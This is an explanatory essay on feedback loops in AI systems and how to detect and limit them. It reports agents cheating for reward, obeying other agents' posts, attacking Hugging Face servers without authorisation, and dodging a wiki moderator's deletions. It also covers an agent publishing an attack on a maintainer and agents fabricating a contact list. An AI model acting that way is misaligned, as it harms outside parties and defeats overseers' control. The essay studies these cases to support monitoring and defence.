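OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

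These figures are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and depended on the company for their data. They estimate they had slightly over 90% of the participating agents' activity for that week, but most transcripts had small gaps. Their remit did not cover the training in May and June. Because there was too much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

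OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of all tasks (198 of 898). An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

This is the best evidence in the case that a loop spreads more easily when tasks have no acceptable way to give up. However, an agent on an unsolved task also keeps working for longer, which gives it more time to come across the board as well as more reason to use it, and the evidence doesn't separate these two effects. Some of the 198 tasks may also be solvable, since a record of failure doesn't prove a task is impossible.

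### Goals that passed from agent to agent

Messages that agents posted on the board became input to other agents, which often treated them as instructions. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but noted in its reasoning that its task didn't cover this and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent described this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had authorised it.

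Agents also began to divide up the work. Some looked for login details, others coordinated, and some stopped working on their own tasks to find things that might be useful to the group. One described itself as having "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". These agents no longer reasoned about the original goal of solving a particular exercise, although each step towards the new goal had followed from a message on the board.

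Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning, and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people. These refusals weakened the loop, but the agents that left did nothing to stop the others.

According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept working, in many cases for days, because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether a solver used the intended method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra work couldn't have improved their scores. The agents passed the warning about the check to one another on the board, and nothing from outside corrected it.

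### Effects outside OpenAI

Agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public data sets. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the disclosed damage as limited, and Hugging Face said it had found no sign of changes to its public models. The agents also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Modal told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that its own platform "was not compromised in any way".

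The loop escalated mainly in reach. It began with one agent asking for one file and spread to other runs, the internet and several outside parties. It also outlasted any single run. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Those who led the response to the crash a week later didn't know how important the message board was. OpenAI had systems for monitoring agents' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data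 was safe.

### A second message board, on a public wiki

OpenAI describes the incident as the product of a rare and unexpected combination of events. But its agents had also set up a message board on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Reuters reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents. OpenAI said this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

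A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May and a human moderator's first clean-up to 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The deletions should have damped the loop, but the agents responded by making more pages. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Willison presumes it stopped because OpenAI had shut the agents down.

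The wiki had no link to OpenAI's package store and needed no special login. Any public page that agents can edit could serve the same purpose, so securing one store doesn't remove the first condition for a loop to spread. But both cases come from one company within a few months, so they don't show how often other developers' agents would do the same.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to gain reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It adds that it hadn't extended its product safeguards to all internal evaluations, which many outside commentators consider the most important point. Newport blames OpenAI's sloppiness and argues that an ExploitGym system is meant to get round network restrictions and into servers. The security company Bitdefender holds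 OpenAI responsible because it failed to isolate its tests. Governance Intelligence quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools as saying that people, not an AI, had decided to switch safeguards off.

Critics of the word "rogue" also worry that it suggests a machine has its own motives. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, similarly objects to a podcaster's description of the agents as a series of "AI civilisations".

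Others think that rejecting the word "rogue" makes the incident sound too harmless. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts that the model was still trying to maximise its test score. But he points out that the same is true in the classic thought experiment where a machine told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal so competently, and nobody would be reassured that the machine had kept its goal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agents were rogue in the sense that they did something clearly unintended.

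Part of this dispute is whether the agents did what OpenAI had asked, and the evidence suggests they didn't. In the same article, the security researcher Alan Woodward said that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". He was speaking before OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning, in which some agents called the attack unauthorised and outside their task before joining it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt, so readers can't judge how clearly the prompt set the limits.

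The engineering view, that the fault lay more in the model's surroundings than in the model itself, has strong support. In later preliminary tests, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and surrounding program from its products. This suggests that much of the behaviour depended on choices people made about the test environment.

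The model mattered too. NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* summarises computer scientist Justin Cappos's view that models pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded those means. Live Science describes the models as acting with considerable autonomy and OpenAI's security as failing to contain them. That is more accurate than saying the models followed their instructions or calling them "rogue". The second label fits poorly because the 1,200 agents mostly followed each other's messages, while a few refused.

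### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent running outside any laboratory published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun had proposed a small performance improvement (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, who reviews proposed changes, closed the request because, according to PC Gamer, that job was open only to human contributors. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It later published an apology.

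In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructs the account's activity from public records. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern suggests that a program was doing the work, but a person may still have told it to retaliate.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement. The operator had set up the agent on OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent scheduled its own checks for replies to its work, answered those replies and blogged about what it was doing. The operator said they usually responded to its reports with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Read literally, one sentence in the statement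 is an admission that they told the agent what to say, but the context suggests that the word "not" is missing.

Several of the conditions for escalation were present. The agent needed access to GitHub, where programmers share code, to propose fixes, but it didn't need the ability to publish articles about named people without approval. The personality file it read at the start of each session included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back when necessary, so it had little encouragement to accept a rejection. The operator followed its work mainly through the blog, so they could read the attack only after it was public.

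The personality file may also have created a slower feedback loop, because it invited the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The operator didn't know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared or whether the agent had written it, and nobody can tell without earlier versions of the file. If the agent did write it, earlier experiences could have made the agent more combative before it ever dealt with Shambaugh.

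Shambaugh, the target of the post, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well behave this way unprompted, but notes that an operator could easily tell it to. 404 Media urges caution because people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Still, the operator's own account establishes a lack of supervision. After hearing about the negative reaction, they told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

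## Detecting a feedback loop in operation

Operators often learn about a feedback loop from its consequences, such as an absurd price, a huge bill or a hostile blog post. To find it earlier, they have to measure how much of a system's input results from its own earlier outputs. Ordinary monitoring rarely does this, because it compares predictions with outcomes without checking whether the system influenced them.

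### Why accuracy checks can miss a loop

Operators usually test a deployed model on recent data, but the model has already influenced those data. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. The model has learned from old logs that news gets many clicks. The engine features results that the model rates as news, which brings them more clicks, and the extra clicks raise their ratings. An engineer who checks last week's logs will find that highly rated results get many clicks, as the model predicts.

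A feedback loop can also make a model look less accurate than it is. The hospital's readmission model looked worse than guessing because the follow-up care it triggered prevented readmissions it had predicted. So a model's accuracy, whether good or bad, doesn't show whether there is a loop.

Looking for patterns in the logs doesn't settle the question either. A result that is popular today will probably be popular tomorrow whatever the model predicts, so successive predictions nearly always correlate. Wager and colleagues therefore define feedback as a difference between two versions of tomorrow's prediction:

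feedback = (prediction after publishing today's prediction) − (prediction if the model had never published any)

For any one item, the operator sees only the first of these. The methods below are different ways to estimate the second.

A rising share of near-zero prediction errors can be a warning sign of a feedback loop, and operators can check for it without running an experiment. In their simulations, Veprikov and colleagues tracked the share of a model's errors that fell in a narrow band around zero. If that share keeps rising although nobody has improved the model, the outcomes may be moving towards the predictions. A run of easy cases would have the same effect, so a rise is only a reason to investigate.

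### A group that the system leaves alone

The most direct way to detect a feedback loop is to switch the system off for some people. A news site could pick 5% of its readers at random and show them articles in order of publication. It would then compare them with the other readers on something the recommender doesn't control, such as answers to a survey about their interests.

Say that over an election year, interest in politics rises from 20% to 24% in the untouched group and from 20% to 35% among everyone else. The recommender accounts for about 11 points of the increase, and the other 4 would have happened anyway. This comparison measures the recommender's whole effect, including any part that doesn't feed back into its input. To isolate the loop, the site needs another group whose recommender works normally but never updates their profiles. If interest in that group rises to only 28%,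 the 7-point difference between 28% and 35% comes from the recommender's responses to readers' earlier clicks.

An experimenter with few participants can compare each person with themselves. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) used a Firefox extension that switched between four versions of the new tab page in five-day blocks, without telling users when. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, but habits formed in one block may carry over into the next. Five-day blocks are also too short to reveal a loop that takes months to develop.

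An untouched comparison group works only if the system's effects don't reach it. Readers in the group talk to readers outside it, and a homeowner who never sees an automated estimate still sells in a market that other people's estimates have moved. In both cases the comparison makes the effect look smaller than it is. Switching a model off may also be impractical. Wager and colleagues point out that large software systems often depend on a model so heavily that nobody knows how the systems should behave without it.

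### A fixed reference set

A reference set is a collection of cases whose answers the system couldn't have influenced. The operator scores every new version of the model on the same cases and compares the result with that version's accuracy on live data.

A company might use a model to mark customer complaints as urgent or not. Staff see the model's label before entering their own, and the company retrains the model on their labels. Over a year, the model's agreement with staff rises from 85% to 95%. On 500 older complaints, which staff labelled before the model existed, its accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. Staff have probably begun to copy the model. The face experiment could similarly measure people's growing bias because the researchers knew that exactly half of the arrays were more sad.

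The gap could also exist because the company has changed its products and the old complaints no longer resemble the new ones. The company can check by asking some staff to label new complaints without seeing the model's answers. If the model agrees with those labels 95% of the time too, the staff haven't simply been copying it.

A reference set can't detect a loop that leaves the model unchanged. A chatbot with fixed weights will score the same every month, even if its users' beliefs are drifting. The set also loses its value if developers repeatedly choose the version that does best on it, because they will gradually fit the model to those 500 cases.

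### Randomised decisions

Randomised decisions provide outcomes that selective observation misses. A lender that would otherwise reject 4,000 applicants a year could approve 80 of them (2%) at random. If 12 of the 80 default, the estimated default rate for all 4,000 is 15%. With so few loans, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 23%. If the model had forecast 30% for this group, the lender would still have good evidence that the forecast was too high.

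The lender has to record the 2% probability of selection, because each of these loans represents 50 rejected applicants when the lender retrains the model. It must also choose the applicants at random. If loan officers pick the most promising 80, the lender will learn little about the rest from the sample.

These loans test the rejections but not the interest rates. To find out whether high rates cause defaults, the lender would have to randomise the rate. In general, the operator has to randomise the step that the suspected loop runs through. That is sometimes unacceptable. A hospital can't withdraw life-saving treatment at random, but it might hide the mortality forecast from doctors for a random group of patients and compare their survival rate with that of the other patients.

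Another obstacle is that some of the 80 borrowers will default, and random patrols or recommendations will often be worse than the system's own choices. Rare outcomes also need much larger samples. If only 1% of borrowers defaulted, a sample of 80 would contain no defaults about 45% of the time.

### Small random changes to predictions

Wager and colleagues wanted a method that would work without switching anything off or knowing where a loop might run. Theirs has three steps:

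1. Add a small random number to each prediction before publishing it, and keep a record of the number.
2. Let the system run as usual until it makes its next predictions.
3. Check whether the new predictions depend on the random numbers.

Nothing else is related to those numbers, so any dependence on them must come from feedback. This method works even when the underlying signal drifts, unlike the calculation from two successive retrainings described earlier, because the drift affects raised and lowered predictions alike.

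Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of 10,000 products. It raises a randomly chosen half of the forecasts by 1 and lowers the rest by 1. Staff give products with higher forecasts better shelf space. The next week, the sales figures fed to the model average 20.3 for the raised products and 19.7 for the lowered ones. The difference of 2 in the forecasts has caused a difference of 0.6 in the inputs, so raising a forecast by 1 raises the next input by 0.3.

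If the next forecast rises one for one with that input, the loop gain is 0.3. A deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027, so the loop is damping and won't run away. But it still magnifies a steady bias. A model that adds 1 too many every week will end up 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, too high.

The gain also depends on how strongly the model reacts to its input. In Wager and colleagues' linear version, it is

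β = w·γ

where γ is the change in the input per unit of forecast, here 0.3, and w is the model's weight on that input. With w = 2, the gain is 0.6 and the loop magnifies a steady bias 2.5 times. With w = 4, it is 1.2 and the forecasts run away. An engineer who makes the model more responsive can therefore destabilise the loop even if staff and customers behave exactly as before.

The standard error of the shop's estimate of β is about s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the next forecasts, σ is the standard deviation of the random changes and n is the number of products. With s = 5, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.05, so the true gain probably lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Halving the random changes would double the error, and the shop would need 40,000 products to get back to 0.05. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that larger changes measure the feedback better but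 make the published forecasts worse. The shop can also reduce the error by first subtracting the part of next week's forecast that today's forecast predicts. If that part accounts for three quarters of the variance, the standard error halves.

Feedback may not follow a straight line. A search result might get no benefit from a higher score until it crosses the threshold for being featured. Wager and colleagues therefore also fit a curve that can bend and jump. They tested this on a search engine classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from its logs, added artificial feedback according to half a dozen rules, and simulated five rounds. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although they had specified where to expect a jump. Because the test used old data and artificial feedback, it doesn't establish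 how well the method works in live use.

The method can miss feedback that passes through a group. If a company raises half of the house-price estimates in a neighbourhood and lowers the other half, the neighbourhood's average stays the same, and buyers who respond to the average won't react. To detect this feedback, the company would have to raise or lower all the estimates in a neighbourhood together, which leaves far fewer cases to compare.

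Loops that run through other companies' systems are even harder to detect. In the earlier example of five programs that reserve computing capacity, reservations grow by a fifth each round. If one company adds a single unit to its own reservation, its next reservation is unaffected, because the change has only reached its rivals. A round later, its reservation is 0.36 units higher than it would otherwise have been. From either figure, the company would wrongly conclude that the loop was damping.

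### How far a platform can move its users

An outside investigator can't add noise to a platform's predictions, but may still be able to measure how strongly the platform influences people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change in users' behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

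Here z(u) is the user's data under the current algorithm, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what that data would be under a different algorithm f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance.

Since P is the maximum effect of any change the firm could make, measuring the effect of a single change gives a lower bound on P without testing every possible algorithm, which would be impossible. The investigator doesn't need to know how the firm's algorithm works, what its objective is or who the firm's competitors are. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, personalised decisions increase performative power, and competition reduces it. Two firms offering perfect substitutes can have no performative power, because users who dislike a change leave.

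*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the arrangement of web search results affects what people click. Its example was the European Commission's case against Google, which was fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service over rivals in search results. The researchers built a browser extension, Powermeter, that randomly rearranged the results page each time a participant searched. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

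Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, the reduction was 66%. The effect on Bing was larger, but less certain because participants rarely used it. These reductions show that clicks depend partly on the order of results, not only on people's fixed preferences.

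The participants were a small group of volunteers, and the experiment measured immediate clicks, not lasting changes in what people search for or believe. Performative power also covers only half of a feedback loop, the system's effect on its users. A loop also requires the changed behaviour to affect the system's later output. For example, if a result dropped from 100 clicks to 58 after losing the top spot, a search engine that learned from raw clicks might wrongly treat it as less relevant. Engineers have long known about this problem and have developed ways to correct click data for position.

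### Warning signs in a running agent

An agent can repeat a loop thousands of times before a randomised experiment would produce a result. Its operator therefore needs signals to check while the agent is running, even after scanning the agent's code for missing limits.

| Signal | What to measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | The same request followed by the same error | The same search in different words |
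| Growing context | Tokens per call, compared with work completed | A history that the program keeps summarising |
| Spending rate | Cost per hour and per finished task | A slow, cheap loop |
| New background processes | Scripts, timers and rules that outlast the task | Processes on someone else's server |
| Traffic to shared stores | How many agents write, and how many read what they wrote | Messages that look like ordinary files |

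Each signal is more useful alongside a measure of progress. A long history is normal for an agent that has reduced 40 mismatched records to five, but worrying if all 40 remain. For the accounting agent with the $50,000 bill, counting failures on the corrupted record might have raised an alarm within seconds.

The relay between Ash and Flux cost little, but its duration would have stood out. Ash reported that the setup was complete, but a list of active processes would have shown the two scripts it had left running. An operator should therefore take these measurements from the computer, the bill and the store's logs, not from the agent's reports.

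Counters can't judge whether an unusual action is acceptable, so developers often have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published with the primer in December, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee because several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

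### Totals across many runs

A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time can miss a loop that runs through many agents. If an operator runs 1,000 agents a day and about 1% of them normally leave a note in a shared store, the usual total is about ten. If 30 agents leave notes one day, each of their transcripts still contains a single harmless-looking note, but independent agents would almost never produce a total that high by chance.

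The operator can also use the totals to make a rough estimate of the loop gain. If 30 agents post for the first time in one hour, 36 in the next and 43 in the third, the number is growing by about a fifth each hour. The operator has to check that it didn't launch more agents during that time, and that the agents weren't all responding to the same outside event, such as a broken tool.

Per-agent alarms might not have caught the July message board at OpenAI. The agents that used it sent about 58 messages and files each on average, so an alarm set at 100 per agent would have missed any agent near that average, even though the combined total was very large.

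To calculate such totals, an operator needs records from different parts of the system in one place. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review from November, reports that companies' monitoring tools often watch each part of a system in isolation. Adding more alarms may not help, because badly calibrated monitors produce so many unhelpful alerts that staff start ignoring them or switch them off, according to research by Leest and colleagues cited in the same review.

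A group of agents may also become harder to interpret than any single agent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate through hidden messages, or that their communication may gradually drift until people can't understand it. Counting contacts between agents would still work if the language drifted, and perhaps also if the messages were hidden, provided they passed through a store that the operator controls.

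### Monitoring in practice in 2026

The most detailed public account of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

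Rao and colleagues report that there is too little research on feedback loops between people and AI. One workshop participant called these loops something "we're not thinking about enough". Others asked how to document how people change their behaviour as they use a system. Questions about human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, which suggests to Rao and colleagues that researchers have neglected them.

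The methods described above have several other gaps. Reference sets need correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. Comparisons over time need a baseline, and participants weren't sure that operators had recorded one. Detecting slow effects requires long observation, which adds cost. When a system runs on many machines, its logs may be scattered across them, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same moment.

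Drift is harder to measure when operators respond quickly to what their monitoring finds, because the response also changes the data. If a company corrects a chatbot every time complaints rise, the number of complaints may stay level while the underlying fault gets worse. To measure the drift, the company would have to record its corrections and include them in the analysis.

Feedback loops are also hard to detect because different organisations often hold the relevant information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main sources of information for monitoring the most advanced models: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the resulting applications, and records of harm. A developer may see requests to its model without knowing what a customer's application does with the answers, while the customer sees its users but not the changes in the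 model. Privacy rules and business contracts can prevent them from combining their records, so neither may be able to follow a complete loop.

NIST's guidance on generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for monitoring after release. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), testing before release isn't enough, partly because users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. But NIST found few agreed standards for what to measure or how, and some participants said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. In the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), the most frequently reported difficulties were tracing a problem to its cause and lacking skills or suitable organisation.

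This evidence mostly records what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't measure how many deployed systems contain harmful loops or how often operators detect them.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can reveal a feedback loop that crosses organisations, because one company may report the cause and another the damage. OpenAI connected its agents' activity with the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Without that disclosure, the connection might have taken longer to find.

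Rao and colleagues describe AI incident reporting as still immature. The OECD, MIT and others keep public databases or trackers of AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and experts disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". No central body collects the reports. Some workshop participants didn't know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Incident reporting depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic events. Journalists will write about a $24 million book about flies, but probably not about a pricing program that keeps petrol slightly too expensive. Companies have little incentive to publicise their own failures, and much of the relevant information is commercially secret. Agents' activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. A count of published incidents therefore can't show how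 common feedback loops are, and a rising count may only mean that more people are looking for them.

Harm is hardest to report when a loop spreads it thinly over many people. Paeth and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that such harm may be unobservable in any individual case. The bank whose forecasts caused half of its defaults would probably receive no incident reports, because no borrower could tell whether a lower interest rate would have prevented their default. The bank could detect the harm only by comparing groups of borrowers, and it would have to set up that comparison before it had received any complaints.

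## Limiting and stopping a feedback loop

An operator who finds a harmful loop can lower its gain, cut the path from output to input, cap its total effect or restore an earlier state. The right choice depends on how fast the loop runs, what carries its state and who controls the systems it passes through. Financial markets have used such measures the longest, and the measures may have made matters worse in some cases.

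### What each remedy changes and costs

| Remedy | Examples | Loops it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the gain | Slower retraining, limits on the size of each change | Retraining and pricing loops that swing or grow slowly | Slower response to real changes |
| Cut the path | Isolation, narrow permissions, separate memory | Loops that spread between agents or systems | Loss of useful information |
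| Cap the total | Limits on turns, time or money | Fast loops with a definite task, such as an agent's | Interrupted work, and harm up to the limit |
| Restore an earlier state | An older model, cleared notes | Loops whose whole state the operator holds | Loss of good work, and a possible restart of the loop |

One way to lower the gain is to apply only part of each update. Suppose an operator moves a forecast a share s of the way to the value that retraining suggests. A loop gain of g then becomes

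1 − s + s·g

In the traffic example, where the average outcome is 10 − 1.2 × forecast, g is −1.2 and the swings keep widening. Halving each update (s = 0.5) changes the gain to −0.1, and the forecasts run 5, 4.5, 4.55 and settle near 4.55. This fails in the runaway example, where g is 1.2, because halving each update reduces the gain only to 1.1 and no positive value of s brings it below 1. A runaway loop needs a weaker response, for instance from a model that gives less weight to the input the loop affects.

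Slower retraining has a similar weakness. If a loop grows by a fifth each round, monthly rounds give staff more time than weekly ones, but the loop keeps growing. When people also react to earlier models, a longer wait can raise the gain per round, as it did for the bank that waited for its borrowers to settle.

Limiting the size of each change turns exponential growth into linear growth. If the runaway forecast can rise by at most 5 per round, then after twenty rounds it reaches 100 instead of nearly 1,900. But if demand really jumps by 100, the forecast also needs twenty rounds to catch up.

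Cutting the path works best when a loop spreads through connections the task doesn't need. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating work pass on only the permissions for that work, and that the receiving program recheck its authority before every privileged action. Separate memory for each job keeps one job's mistakes out of the next, but it also keeps out useful lessons. Reweighting a police force's records or keeping a language model's original training data is a milder version of this remedy, because it only weakens the path into the training data and leaves the system's decisions alone.

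An operator can cap a total without understanding the loop, so a cap is a good first protection for agents. A cap is less useful for a recommender, which is supposed to run all year and has no natural total to exceed.

A rollback has to cover everything that carries the loop's state. OpenAI's rebuilt package store had a new message board within days, perhaps partly because training had already shaped the model's weights. Files can also keep a mistake going after people have corrected it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name.

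Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, even though people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. A person eventually ended the search. Deleting the file and the agents' notes about it would probably have worked better than sending another message in the chat. Reid and colleagues also suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

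Some effects cannot be rolled back. An operator can delete an agent's notes, but cannot recall an email that a customer has already read or erase a belief that a user has formed.

### Knight Capital's missing count

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, took on positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of the program counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the count elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the old code.

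In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server. The old code kept sending orders because it no longer received the count. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

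The count had been part of a damping loop, since every share traded reduced the number left to trade. Knight's engineers had accidentally broken that loop. Anyone who cuts a path to stop a harmful loop should therefore check which useful corrections depend on that path.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the right account, the one that collected the unexplained trades, but exceeding it didn't block new orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If the positions grew at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

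The people who might have stopped the program had poor information. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. The main risk monitor depended on someone watching it, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to roll back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

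### The duty to check orders first

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the final text in the Federal Register, requires brokers with direct access to a market to limit their financial exposure systematically. Their controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

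The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under this rule, without admitting or denying the findings. When Knight first assessed its controls under the rule, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked. It did not properly consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk accidentally traded on test data, and it responded by fixing that desk's system.

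The rule has not ended such faults. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists problems FINRA's examiners find at firms. Some firms use several separate control systems and miss the total across them. Others raise a limit for the day without making sure it returns to its old value. An operator of many AI agents could easily make both mistakes.

### Market-wide halts in the United States

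Checks at each broker can't stop a fall that comes from thousands of firms selling at once. For that, exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt activity automatically once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The current US thresholds, as *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains, depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Halt in all US share trading |
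|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average price over the previous five minutes.

The exchanges arrived at these numbers through trial and error. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) includes the New York Stock Exchange's account of the history. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day. The first circuit breakers followed in 1988, with thresholds of 250 and 400 points, which were then about 12% and 19% of the index. But a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. The exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points by 27 October 1997, but the Dow reached it that day after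 falling only 4.54%.

Trading stopped for half an hour that day. After it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the second threshold and closed the market until the next morning. Many observers thought the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling after the first halt.

In 1998 the exchanges set the thresholds for a market-wide halt in share trading at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to trigger a halt in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and then recovered. The present thresholds were approved in 2012.

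### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. If the CSI 300 index rose or fell by 5%, trading halted for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, the market closed for the day. The breaker was triggered on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. On 7 January the market closed for the day only half an hour into the morning, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, the index took one minute to reach the 7% limit, the German broadcaster DW reported.

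The Chinese regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. Xinhua's *China suspends stock market 'circuit breaker'* (2016) quotes the regulator's view that the breaker's negative effects outweighed its positive ones. However, the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, according to a statement in Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*.

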